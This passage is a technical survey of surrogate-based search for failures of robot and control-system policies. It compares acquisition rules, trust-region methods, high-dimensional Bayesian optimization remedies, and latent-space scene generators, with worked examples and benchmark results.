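*Information-gain rules* are meant to make predictions accurate everywhere, not only near the border. Liao and colleagues use several of them to choose trials for a real robot arm. The simplest is to run the scenario with the largest posterior standard deviation, which is x = 0.5 in the example. Another is to choose the rollout that would most reduce the average variance over all scenarios. A rollout at x = 0.5 would lower that average by 0.054 cm², compared with 0.020 cm² at x = 0.95, which is close to both an earlier rollout and the edge of the table.

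*BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, measures how much a rollout's outcome y would reveal about the surrogate itself:

BALD(x) = H[y | x] − E_ω H[y | x, ω]

H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, and ω is one version of the surrogate that fits the data. The score is high when each version predicts confidently but the versions disagree. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and constant noise η, the score equals ½ ln(1 + s²/η²), so it ranks scenarios in the same order as the standard deviation of the margin. The two rankings can differ when some scenarios are noisier than others. If the cup slips from the gripper in half of all attempts at one position, and every version of the surrogate predicts this, the outcome is unpredictable but BALD is zero, because another attempt would give no information about which version is correct.

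*EPIG*, or expected predictive information gain, measures what a rollout at x would reveal about the outcome y* in another scenario x*, averaged over a distribution of such target scenarios:

EPIG(x) = E_x* [ I(y; y* | x, x*) ]

I is the mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The tester can choose the distribution of targets. If it covers all scenarios evenly, EPIG improves predictions across all of them. A tester looking for failures could instead draw the targets from scenarios with predicted margins near zero, which would bring EPIG closer to a level-set rule.

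The table compares the rules on the two positions. Margins and improvements are in centimetres.

| Rule | x = 0.5 | x = 0.95 | Choice | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 13% | 20% | 0.95 | one failure quickly |
| Expected improvement | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.95 | the worst failure |
| Lower confidence bound, κ = 3 | −0.83 | −0.71 | 0.5 | the worst failure, with less risk of missing it |
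| Thompson sampling | 36% of draws | 64% of draws | varies | several different failures |
| Straddle score | 0.37 | 0.37 | tie | a map of the failure region |
| Standard deviation (same ranking as BALD) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.5 | a map of the margin everywhere |

### Restarts and local search

A global search uses every past result and can in principle find the minimum eventually, but a local search often reaches a good solution sooner. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Ng (2017), in *Trust Region Based Stochastic Optimization with Adaptive Restart*, combine the two. A Gaussian process over the whole space decides where to look, and a cheap local search then moves downhill from there. Their method is a forerunner of SOAR (stochastic optimization with adaptive restarts), and it works as follows:

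1. Run a well-spread set of initial scenarios and fit the global Gaussian process.
2. Start a local search at the scenario with the highest expected improvement, inside a small box called a *trust region*.
3. Estimate the slope of the margin from a few nearby rollouts, predict the lowest point in the box and run that scenario.
4. Divide the actual drop in the margin by the predicted drop. If the ratio is 0.25 or less, stay put and halve the box. If it is higher, move the centre of the box to the new scenario, and if it is above 0.75, also enlarge the box by 20%.
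5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is larger than the current size of the box divided by its initial size, stop the local search, add its final point to the global model and return to step 2. Otherwise, return to step 3.

Step 5 controls the switch between local and global search. A box at or above its initial size never triggers a restart. At each check, the probability of a restart is 50% for a box that has shrunk to half its initial size and 75% for one that has shrunk to a quarter. A local search therefore continues while it makes progress and ends soon after it stalls.

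Each time the box moves, the local search needs d + 1 rollouts to estimate the slope, where d is the number of scenario parameters, or 2d + 1 to estimate the curvature as well. The cup scene has four parameters, so each move takes five or nine rollouts.

Mathesen and colleagues compared the method with Efficient Global Optimization (EGO), the standard search that combines a Gaussian process with expected improvement. A search succeeded if it ended in a target zone around the true minimum that covered 5% of the space. On a one-dimensional wave with 500 evaluations, the version that estimates curvature succeeded in 97.8% of repetitions and EGO in 74%. On a function with many local minima, the two performed about equally, with 89.4% for the curvature version and 91% for EGO. On a two-dimensional function with 200 evaluations, the restarting method succeeded in 94% of repetitions and EGO in 50%.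 Mathesen and colleagues also tried a more random rule for choosing restart points, because expected improvement can cluster rollouts in one promising region. On the function with many local minima, this rule lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 74.8%.

These budgets are too large to show that restarts save rollouts. The chance that 500 random points all miss a zone covering 5% of the range is less than one in a billion, so random sampling would also have found it almost every time. Restarts more clearly improve precision. On the two-dimensional function, 45% of the restarting searches ended in a zone around the minimum covering a hundred-millionth of the space, whereas only 38% of EGO's runs reached a zone covering 1%. This precision helps a tester who wants the exact worst failure, but matters little if any violation will do.

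*Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi et al., 2019) applied SOAR to safety margins and reported that it found violations faster than existing test-generation methods. If SOAR finds no violations, its model gives an estimate of how certain the tester can be that none exist. According to Corso and colleagues, this version uses Gaussian processes for the local regions too, and leaves a region when it stops producing improvements. In the 2020 round of an annual falsification competition, the toolbox S-TaLiRo used SOAR on every benchmark except one variant of a steam-condenser model (*ARCH-COMP 2020*, Ernst et al., 2020).

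### Several simulators at once

A laboratory with ten copies of the simulator can run ten scenarios at once. Choosing the ten with the highest scores works badly because they are usually almost identical. In the two-rollout example, the expected improvement is 0.107 at x = 1.0 and 0.098 at x = 0.95, so a batch of two would put the cup in nearly the same place twice.

One solution is to choose the scenarios in turn and pretend that each has already returned its predicted margin. This works because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the rollouts are, not on their results. After choosing x = 1.0, the tester adds the predicted margin of 0.32 cm there as a made-up result and recomputes the scores. The expected improvement falls from 0.098 to 0.004 at x = 0.95, but only from 0.066 to 0.063 at x = 0.5. Of these three candidates, the second simulator therefore runs x = 0.5. The real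 results replace the made-up ones when they arrive.

Thompson sampling can run simulations in parallel without an extra mechanism, since each simulator can run the scenario at the lowest point of its own random draw from the surrogate. Some methods are designed to select batches, such as TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimization described by Ramezani. At every step, TuRBO selects a batch of candidates from a trust region around the best scenario so far.

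Running rollouts in parallel batches saves time, but the model updates less often. Thirty one-minute rollouts take half an hour one at a time, with the model updated before each choice. In batches of ten they take three minutes, but the model updates only after each batch. Ten simulators can also run 300 random rollouts in half an hour, and 299 are enough for a 95% chance of finding a failure if the base failure rate is 1%. A surrogate search that uses only one of the ten simulators has to find a failure within 30 rollouts to be as fast.

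### Choosing robot trials by information and cost

On a real robot, the order of the trials also affects the total effort, because changing the scene takes work. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) include this effort in the acquisition function. They aim to estimate how well each of several policies performs on each of many tasks without testing every combination thoroughly.

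The surrogate is a small neural network that receives a random code identifying the policy and a numerical encoding of the written task instruction. The encoding gives extra weight to the verb, because otherwise instructions that shared a noun got encodings that were too similar, even if they called for different actions. The network predicts a probability of success or, for continuous scores, a distribution with two peaks, because robots often either fail completely or make at least some progress.

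To measure uncertainty, Anwar and colleagues run the network ten times with randomly chosen units switched off and compute a BALD score from the disagreement between the ten predictions. They then divide the score by the cost of switching tasks:

score = BALD / (λ × switching cost + 1)

The constant λ sets how much the switching cost matters. Suppose λ is 1, and another policy on the current task would yield 0.3 units of information. A new task would yield 0.5 units but has a switching cost of 1, so its score is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and the experimenter stays with the current task. If the new task also required a different robot, raising the switching cost to 3, its score would drop to 0.125.

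The procedure starts by running every policy three times on one random task. In each later round, it selects the policy-task pair with the best score, runs it three times, and retrains the network. One selection in ten is random instead. A variant chooses a task by the summed scores of all policies and then tests every policy on it, which is closer to how laboratories usually work.

For the comparison, Anwar and colleagues replayed results from existing evaluations and from the simulated benchmark MetaWorld rather than running new robot trials. Each trial cost 0.5 units, plus switching costs.

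| Data | Policies | Tasks | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER (real robot) | 5 | 81 | 1 for different objects, 2 for a new type of task |
| OpenVLA (two real robots) | 4 | 29 | 1 for a new task, 3 for a different robot |
| MetaWorld, different policies | 10 | 50 | 1 if the main object changes |
| MetaWorld, stages of one policy's training | 11 | 50 | 1 if the main object changes |

They compared random selection with information-based selection, with and without switching costs, using 1,500 trials and three repetitions. They report the results as curves, without numerical values. The information-based rules gave clearly better estimates of average performance than random selection, often at lower cost, but were only marginally better at predicting the full distribution of outcomes. Choosing whole tasks was generally more efficient on the HAMSTER and OpenVLA data, which have few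 policies. On MetaWorld, choosing individual combinations with the cost-aware rule usually gave more accurate estimates of average performance.

The data and the simple cost model limit these results. The HAMSTER evaluation tested each combination only once, so the scores for repeated trials came from an assumed spread around that one score. The 1,500 trials amount to 500 selections, enough to test all 116 OpenVLA combinations more than four times, so the selection method can matter only early in the run. The cost model assigns every trial the same cost, even if a failure leaves spilled milk to clean up.

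The BALD score favors tasks that would make the estimates more accurate, which are not always the tasks most likely to fail. Suppose all ten predictions give a policy a 5% chance of success at pouring milk. The predictions agree, so the task scores zero, although 95% of its trials would be expected to fail. For another task, five predictions give a 90% chance of success and five give 10%. That task scores 0.53 bits and is chosen first, although only half of its trials would be expected to fail.

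Estimation helps more with finding tasks a policy handles badly, because accurate estimates of average performance identify those tasks without a separate search. Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a policy fails in 1% of attempts at a task, a surrogate that predicts certain success has an error of only 0.01 in its success probability, so it can look accurate while missing every failure. Anwar and colleagues leave the search for the worst-performing tasks to future work and note that it would require a different sampling strategy.

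## Scenes described by many parameters

The examples so far varied one parameter, the cup's position. A realistic test scene has dozens, and a Gaussian process learns less from each rollout as parameters are added. The size of this drop depends on how the tester encodes the scene as a vector and on what the kernel assumes about each entry.

### Turning a scene into a vector

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding failures of pick-and-place policies, describes each scene with eight parameters. Five are continuous: the object's friction, mass, size and off-centre weight, and an error in the robot's joint positions. One is the number of obstacles, from 0 to 5. The last two, the object's shape and its placement, are categorical. Friction runs from 0.05 to 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a change from 0.05 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 0.6 to 1.2.

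A fuller description of a modest tabletop scene, with three objects and a seven-jointed arm, needs 36 numbers:

| Part of the scene | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position (two coordinates) and rotation of each object | 9 |
| Size, mass and friction of each object | 9 |
| Table height | 1 |
| Camera position and orientation | 6 |
| Light: direction (two angles), brightness, colour | 4 |
| Starting angles of the arm's joints | 7 |

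Even this lets the tester resize each object but not change its shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) changes the shape by moving selected points on the object's surface, called handles. It uses a gradient-free optimizer to search for small deformations that make a policy fail. Five handles that can each move in three dimensions would add 15 parameters to the 36.

Rotations need some care because 359° and 1° are almost the same angle but far apart as numbers. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine solves this but adds one entry per angle.

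### Categories and impossible scenes

ROBOGATE's object shapes are box, cylinder, sphere and irregular. Numbering them 1 to 4 would put a box three times as far from an irregular object as from a cylinder, for no physical reason. The usual fix gives each shape its own entry, set to 1 for the shape in use and 0 otherwise, so that all pairs of shapes are equally far apart. Fitting a separate surrogate to each combination of shape and obstacle count avoids the need for this encoding, but four shapes and six obstacle counts make 24 combinations, so 300 rollouts would leave only 12 or 13 for each. Decision trees, which Kanwal and colleagues use in place of a Gaussian process, can split the data on a category directly.

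Some vectors describe scenes that can't exist. If the centres of a cup and a glass, each 8 cm wide, are placed at random in a 40 cm square, the two objects overlap about 10% of the time. With six such objects there are 15 pairs, and roughly four in five random scenes contain an overlap. A geometric check can reject these scenes before the simulator runs. The acquisition function should score only valid candidates, or the search may keep selecting impossible scenes. Giving invalid scenes an artificial margin is riskier, because it adds an abrupt jump to the function that the surrogate has to fit.

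### Inputs that change during the run

A push on the table or a driver's foot on the throttle is a signal over time, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers. Testers usually set *control points*, which are values at chosen times, and interpolate between them. In one transmission model that Ramezani and colleagues use as a benchmark, seven control points describe the throttle and three describe the brake, making ten parameters in total. Their wind-turbine benchmark has 126. If someone nudges the example table once a second for ten seconds, with a force in two directions, the number of parameters describing the scene grows from 36 to 56.

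Other encodings need fewer numbers. In *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) compared control points with regular pulses and sine waves on 44 requirements, using one, three or five parameters per signal. They repeated every search five times, with a limit of 1,000 simulations. The table shows the results for pulses optimized with TuRBO, the trust-region method from the previous section.

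| Parameters per signal | Requirements violated at least once (of 44) | Successful searches (of 220) | Average simulations per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 165 | 6 |
| 3 | 43 | 214 | 29 |
| 5 | 44 | 209 | 26 |

With one parameter, the search either succeeded very quickly or never succeeded because the encoding couldn't produce a failing signal. With the fifth parameter, the search could succeed on the last requirement, but it became slightly less reliable overall.

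The steam condenser, one of the hardest benchmarks, shows how much the encoding of an input can matter. Its known failure requires an input that switches periodically between its extreme values. When Ramezani and colleagues described the input by 12 or 20 constant segments, none of the eight search methods they tried found a failure. In an earlier test, every optimizer found one when the input was a pulse whose only free parameter was its period. Similarly, a tester who suspects that rhythmic shaking makes a robot fail could search over the period and strength of the shaking instead of 20 separate nudges.

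### Why distances stop being informative

With d parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random scenarios averages d/6. The typical distance therefore grows as √d, while the correlation in a squared-exponential kernel falls exponentially with the squared distance. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at the typical distance is exp(−d/3). The table also lists a length scale that grows as √d and the chance that a random scenario has at least one parameter in the top or bottom 5% of its range.

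| Parameters | Correlation, length scale 0.5 | Correlation, length scale 0.205√d | Chance of being near an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 65% |
| 24 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 36 | 0.000006 | 0.14 | 98% |

With 36 parameters and a fixed length scale, a rollout provides almost no information about any other random scene. The posterior mean equals the prior mean almost everywhere and the standard deviation is nearly uniform, so the acquisition function gives little basis for choosing the next scene. More data helps little. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, measured how many evenly spread points a model with a length scale of 0.5 needs before it treats them as related. It needed about 3,000 points with 18 parameters, and 5,000 weren't enough with 24.

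Researchers disagree about where such a search goes. The common account, which Ramezani and colleagues share, is that it drifts to the edges of the space, where the model is most uncertain. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement behaves differently when the model is uninformed. If the rollouts are uncorrelated and the lowest margin τ is below the prior mean m, the next scenario must have a correlation ρ with the best one so far that satisfies

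ρ √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≥ (m − τ) / σ

If τ is one prior standard deviation below m, ρ must be at least 0.54, so the next scenario lies within about 1.1 length scales of the best one so far. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, that is roughly a quarter of the typical distance between random scenarios, so the search hardly explores.

The proof doesn't rule out drift to the edges. Hvarfner and colleagues expect it when fitting assigns a very long length scale to some parameters, because the model then treats their extreme values as harmless. The proof also covers only expected improvement, whereas a lower confidence bound with a large weight favors uncertain scenarios. Ramezani and colleagues observed standard Bayesian optimization spending most of its simulations at the edges on some benchmarks. A tester should therefore check where the chosen scenarios lie.

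### Remedies and what they assume

*Random embeddings* assume that the margin depends on only a few directions in the space. The best-known version, REMBO, draws a random matrix A, searches over a short vector z and runs the scenario x = Az. Entries of x often fall outside their range, and REMBO moves them to the nearest limit. For example, suppose the tester scales 36 parameters to run from −1 to 1 and fills A with standard normal numbers. If z has four entries, all set to 1, about 22 of the 36 parameters end up at a limit.

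An early falsification tool based on Bayesian optimization, from 2017, used random embeddings (REMBO) and performed about as well as the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES. Ramezani and colleagues object that it needed a different embedding for each example and gave no rule for choosing the number of dimensions. *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, by Letham, Calandra and colleagues, identifies further problems with random embeddings, including the distortion caused by clipping and the low chance that an embedding contains the optimum. Their variant, ALEBO, addresses both problems but still requires the tester to choose the number of dimensions.

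*Trust regions* don't reduce the number of parameters. They shrink the distances. In a box that spans a tenth of each range, the typical correlation for 36 parameters and a length scale of 0.5 rises from 0.000006 to 0.89. TuRBO, which *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) introduced, adjusts the box as it goes. With the settings listed in *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), it works as follows:

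1. Centre a box on the best scenario so far, with sides 0.8 times the range of each parameter.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the rollouts of this local search and use it to choose the next scenario, or a batch, inside the box.
3. After three improvements in a row, double the sides, up to a maximum of 1.6. After a run of rollouts without improvement, halve them.
4. When the sides fall below 0.008, abandon the box and start a new local search.

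The original method can run several boxes at once and gives more rollouts to the promising ones. But the boxes share no data, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) reports no significant gain from using more than one.

*Sparse length-scale priors* keep the whole space and assume that most parameters have little effect. SAASBO, the standard example, gives every parameter a very long length scale unless the rollouts provide clear evidence for a shorter one. It averages over many kernel settings, which makes it slow. *Additive kernels* split the margin into a sum of functions that each depend on a few parameters, such as one for the cup's position and another for the light. If 36 parameters form 12 equally weighted groups of three, two scenes that share only the cup's position and rotation still have a correlation of at least 1/12.

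The simplest remedy changes only the prior on the length scales. Hvarfner and colleagues draw each one from a log-normal distribution whose centre moves with the number of parameters:

ℓᵢ ~ LogNormal(√2 + ½ ln d, √3)

The most likely length scale is then about 0.205√d, or 0.5 for six parameters and 1.23 for 36, so the correlation at the typical distance stays at 0.14 for any d (see the table above). According to *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a fit that starts from short length scales can get stuck because the gradient of the likelihood vanishes, and the prior helps by supplying a gradient towards longer ones.

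Hvarfner and colleagues tested the rescaled prior on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 parameters. It gave the best results on three and was among the top two on the others. SAASBO, which assumes that only a few parameters matter, did better on average on artificial functions where only four or six did. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, reimplemented the leading methods and compared them on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 parameters, with 20 repetitions each. Adding trust regions to a search that already had the rescaled prior brought no improvement on any task. On each of three artificial problems, however, a different method won by a wide margin.

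| Remedy | Assumption | Where a tabletop scene could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Random embedding | a few directions determine the margin | the position of every object matters |
| Trust region | good scenarios lead downhill to a failure | the failure is far from the best scenes so far |
| Sparse prior | most parameters are irrelevant | a failure needs small shifts in many parameters |
| Additive kernel | groups of parameters act separately | glare matters only from certain camera angles |
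| Rescaled prior | the margin changes gradually with each parameter | a few centimetres decide the outcome |

These comparisons don't transfer directly to failure search. The tasks include tuning a simulated walking robot's controller, where any steady improvement counts, but a tester may be looking for a small pocket of failures in a space that mostly looks safe. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that linear models matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 parameters, once a geometric transformation kept them from favoring the boundary of the search space. A benchmark that such a simple model can solve probably contains few isolated pockets.

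### Results on control-system benchmarks

In the 2025 journal version of their study, Ramezani and colleagues tested several of these ideas on falsification. They compared standard Bayesian optimization with TuRBO under four acquisition rules, and with πBO, which multiplies the acquisition score by the tester's prior belief about where failures lie and gradually reduces the prior's influence. The prior they used favoured the ends of each parameter's range. They also ran a line search, which explores along random lines without a surrogate. The baseline alternated between corners of the space, where every parameter is at a limit, and uniformly random points. Each method had 20 attempts per benchmark, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

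The baseline found a failure in all 20 attempts on 48 of the 62 benchmark cases, and no method ever found one on three others. On the remaining 11 cases, the average success rates were:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 80% |
| TuRBO, Thompson sampling | 76% |
| TuRBO, probability of a margin below −1 | 75% |
| TuRBO, probability of a margin below 0 | 70% |
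| Line search | 65% |
| πBO | 40% |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 16% |
| Corners and random points | 9% |

Individual cases vary far more than these averages. In the next table, the number in brackets is the average number of simulations in successful attempts, and TuRBO uses the lower confidence bound.

| Requirement | Parameters | Standard | TuRBO | πBO | Line search | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
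| Transmission, speed limit in the first 4 s | 8 | 100% (165) | 100% (38) | 100% (85) | 100% (13) | 100% (130) |
| The same requirement | 40 | 0% | 100% (242) | 5% (645) | 100% (121) | 0% |
| Transmission, engine speed in fourth gear | 10 | 100% (47) | 30% (679) | 100% (83) | 55% (324) | 100% (5) |
| Transmission, one exact gear sequence | 10 | 0% | 25% (507) | 35% (525) | 25% (568) | 30% (621) |
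| Line of cars, minimum gap | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% | 10% (620) | 0% |
| Aircraft, avoiding the ground | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 60% (350) | 65% (530) | 5% (767) |

Averages over only the successful attempts leave out the simulations run in unsuccessful ones. Across all 20 attempts on the aircraft, TuRBO used about 730 simulations per failure found, standard Bayesian optimization used 3,700 and the baseline used 19,800.

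The two versions of the speed-limit requirement come closest to isolating the effect of the number of parameters. With 40 parameters instead of 8, standard Bayesian optimization and the baseline no longer found failures, and TuRBO needed about six times as many simulations. Two similar requirements showed the same pattern. But the longer encoding also permits different signals, which can make failures more common. The baseline needed 117 simulations with 8 parameters but only 3 with 40 to violate the requirement that fourth gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds. Every method violated three of the four wind-turbine requirements within three simulations, although these had 126 parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the tester also knows how large the failing region is and where it lies.

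TuRBO did poorly on the engine-speed requirement because the failure lies at a corner of the search space. Methods that visit corners find it quickly, but TuRBO searches a box around the best point so far, which rarely reaches a corner. On the gear-sequence requirement, the margin is only ever +1 or −1, so a Gaussian process has no slope to learn from, and the baseline did about as well as the model-based methods.

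The acquisition rule made the largest difference on the line of cars. TuRBO succeeded in 95% of attempts with the lower confidence bound, but never when it maximized the chance of a margin below 0. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 raised the rate to 60%. Ramezani and colleagues found that the lowest achievable margin was slightly below −1, which a tester wouldn't normally know beforehand. The weight κ in their confidence bound grew from 0.37 at the first simulation to 0.97 at the thousandth, well below the value of 3 in the earlier example.

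The standard method in this comparison lacked the rescaled length-scale prior, so its 16% is evidence against older default settings. A better prior might close part of the gap with TuRBO.

### From control signals to robot scenes

Of these results, the baseline's success probably carries over to robots most easily. Heavy, slippery objects at the edge of the arm's reach are plausible failures, and testing such scenes before fitting any model takes only a few dozen simulations. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives three examples from simulated manipulation in which moving one factor further from a base scene lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%: shifting a cup's offset from 20 to 24 cm, turning a tray from −60° to −80°, and shrinking a roller from 0.6 to 0.4 times its original size. But a tabletop scene has fewer meaningful corners than a throttle signal, because a full rotation and a category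 such as the object's shape have no extreme values, and the tester chooses the limits on the cup's position.

The assumption behind long length scales may not hold in the cup example. If positions span 50 cm, the change from success to failure between 20 and 24 cm takes up 8% of the range. A surrogate fitted to success rates would need a short length scale in that direction, while a safety margin might change gradually and cross zero within the same 4 cm.

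Much current robot testing avoids the problem by using few parameters. ROBOGATE has eight, and Liao and colleagues varied only three factors. A standard Gaussian process can handle spaces of that size. Results on the control benchmarks don't show how well it would work on the full 36-number scene, because the benchmarks' parameters are mostly repeated values of one or two signals rather than a mixture of poses, lighting and friction. A direct test would run the same policy with, for example, 5, 15 and 36 free parameters and count the rollouts each takes to reach the first failure.

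Until such results exist, a tester can screen the parameters before the main search. Moving each of the 36 numbers to both ends of its range, one at a time, takes 72 rollouts and shows which have a strong effect on their own. This misses combinations, such as a low camera that causes failures only in bright light. If the tester then keeps the light at a normal level because it seemed harmless, no search over the remaining parameters can find that failure. Learned scene codes can also shorten the vector, with a generative model that determines which parameters vary together.

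## Searching the latent spaces of generative scene models

A generative scene model is a neural network that produces new scenes similar to those in its training data. Its input is a *code*, a list of numbers written z, and its *latent space* is the set of all possible codes. After training on many real tabletops, such a network might turn a six-number code into the 36 numbers that describe the example scene, so the tester only has to search over six numbers.

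### How a code becomes a scene

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder maps each training scene to a small cloud of codes, and the decoder maps codes back to scenes. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + w × KL(codes for the scene ‖ p(z))

The first term makes the decoder reproduce the original scene. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the scene's codes lie from a chosen *prior* p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. It keeps the codes of different training scenes close together, so a new code drawn from the prior usually decodes to a plausible scene.

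A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has a generator that turns random codes into scenes and a critic that learns to score real scenes higher than generated ones, but no encoder. Training alternates between updating the critic to widen the gap in average score and updating the generator to narrow it. A Wasserstein GAN limits how quickly the critic's score can change from one scene to another. Under this limit, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, the least average change that would turn the generated scenes into the real ones. GANs can undergo *mode collapse*, in which most codes decode to a few nearly identical scenes.

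A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Training starts from a real scene x₀ and adds random noise ε in K small steps,

x_k = √(1 − β_k) x_{k−1} + √β_k ε

until almost nothing of the scene remains. A network learns to reverse each step, so it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new scene. The starting noise acts as the code, but it contains as many numbers as the scene, so a plain diffusion model doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. Many versions also add fresh noise during the reverse steps, and the same starting point then leads to a different scene each time. To fit a surrogate over codes, the tester would need a version without that extra noise.

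### What the search gains

When six numbers describe a scene instead of 36, each rollout gives the surrogate more information about other scenes. If every number ranges from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5, the correlation between two scenes a typical distance apart rises from 0.000006 to 0.14.

Codes also avoid many impossible scenes, such as those with overlapping objects, because a generator trained on real tables has no examples of two cups in the same place. Representation can matter a great deal even without learning. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) generated roads to test a simulated car's lane-keeping system. When they drew six random points on a map, only 0.36% of the resulting roads were valid; the rest crossed themselves, turned too sharply or broke another rule. When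 they drew five random curvatures and computed the points from those, 48% were valid. A generative model learns such a representation from data, so an engineer doesn't have to design it.

### One step of the search

A search over codes adapts the loop from the first section:

1. Draw many candidate codes from the prior p(z).
2. Score them with the surrogate and a penalty for improbable codes, and pick the code with the lowest score.
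3. Decode it into a scene x = g(z), and reject the scene if objects overlap.
4. Run the policy and record the safety margin f(g(z)).
5. Add the code and its margin to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 1.

With a lower confidence bound as the acquisition function, the score in step 2 is

J(z) = μ(z) − κ s(z) − λ log p(z)

For a standard normal prior, the last term equals λ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant we can ignore. Suppose κ = 1, and the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.5 ± 0.6 cm for code A, with ‖z‖² = 5, and −0.5 ± 0.6 cm for code B, with ‖z‖² = 20. Of six-number codes drawn from the prior, 54% lie farther from the origin than A, but only 0.3% lie farther than B. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.15 and B scores −0.10, so the search runs B, which has the lower score. With λ = 0.2, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.90, so it runs A.

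A large λ pulls the search towards an unusually average scene, because this penalty is smallest at z = 0 and random codes rarely fall near that point. Only 1.4% of six-number codes lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the typical distance is about 2.4. To avoid this, the tester can apply the penalty only when ‖z‖² exceeds a threshold such as 12.6, below which 95% of random codes fall. If the prior is uniform over a box, every code inside the box has the same probability density, so the penalty has no effect there.

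Published methods often replace the Gaussian process in this loop with gradients, another neural network or repeated sampling.

### Gradients through a traffic model

In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) search the latent space of a VAE trained on recorded traffic. Their method, STRIVE, starts from two seconds of a real traffic scene and changes the next six seconds so that a self-driving planner collides with another vehicle. Each vehicle has its own latent code. The decoder turns these codes into accelerations and passes them through a simple model of vehicle motion, so even an improbable code gives a physically possible path.

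STRIVE searches with gradients, which measure how a small change in each code would affect the objective, instead of fitting a surrogate to the safety margin. The planner is a black box without gradients, so Rempe and colleagues give it a code too and keep adjusting that code to bring the decoded path close to the one the planner actually drives. They then compute gradients through the decoded path instead of the planner. For a rule-based planner, the decoded path ended up 1.23 m from the true path on average, less than a third of the car's length.

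The objective for the other vehicles has four terms:

minimize L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv is a weighted average of squared distances to the planner's car, with most of the weight on the closest vehicle. For two vehicles 2 m and 5 m away, the weights are 95% and 5%. L_prior penalizes improbable codes, L_init penalizes codes far from those of the original scene, and L_coll penalizes leaving the road and collisions among the other vehicles. Rempe and colleagues balanced the terms by inspecting a small set of generated scenarios.

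Of 1,200 initial traffic scenes, fewer than 500 were kept because they seemed likely to produce a useful collision. The rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of the scenes before the search and 27.4% after it. Searching a scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes, which at the 27.4% rate is about 24 minutes per collision. Estimating the gradients by repeatedly making small changes to the scenario would have been about 40 times slower.

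### Generators trained during the search

A tester without a collection of scenes can train the generator on the search's own rollouts. WOGAN, which Peltomäki and colleagues tested on roads, does this with a Wasserstein GAN and a surrogate. It first simulates 60 random roads. In each later round, it trains the surrogate on all results so far and the GAN on a batch weighted toward roads close to failure. The GAN then generates roads until the surrogate predicts an outcome bad enough to meet a threshold, and the simulator runs that road. The threshold is relaxed by 5% after each rejected road. The surrogate is a neural network that takes the decoded road as input, not the latent code. The search samples codes and filters the resulting roads, without using gradients to find better codes.

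A road counted as a failure if more than 95% of the car's body left its lane at any moment. In two hours, WOGAN found an average of 31.3 failing roads in 254 simulations, compared with 21.5 in 201 for a genetic algorithm with mutations designed for roads and 8.7 in 338 for random sampling. WOGAN's failing roads were less varied, with a typical distance between them of 11.5, compared with 16.9 for the genetic algorithm and 16.4 for random sampling.

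Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, evaluated the trained generator itself. They trained it with 1,500 simulations, or 300 for roads, then drew the same number of new tests from it, again filtered by the surrogate, and recorded whether any failed. They repeated this 50 times and compared the results with random samples of the same size. Since training also uses simulations, the table adds a calculated success rate for random sampling with twice the budget.

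| Requirement | Random sampling | Random, double budget | WOGAN generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified lane keeping, 5 curvatures | 22% | 39% | 88% |
| Simplified lane keeping, 7 curvatures | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Transmission, speed below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | 74% | 93% | 100% |
| Transmission, speed always below 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Engine fuel control | 90% | 99% | 42% |
| Aircraft, avoiding the ground | 6% | 12% | 0% |

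The generator still has an advantage on the first two requirements after accounting for training, although the advantage is smaller on the second. The surrogate caused the poor result on fuel control because its predictions were inaccurate for margins close to zero. Without the surrogate's filter, the same generators found a failure in 96% of repetitions.

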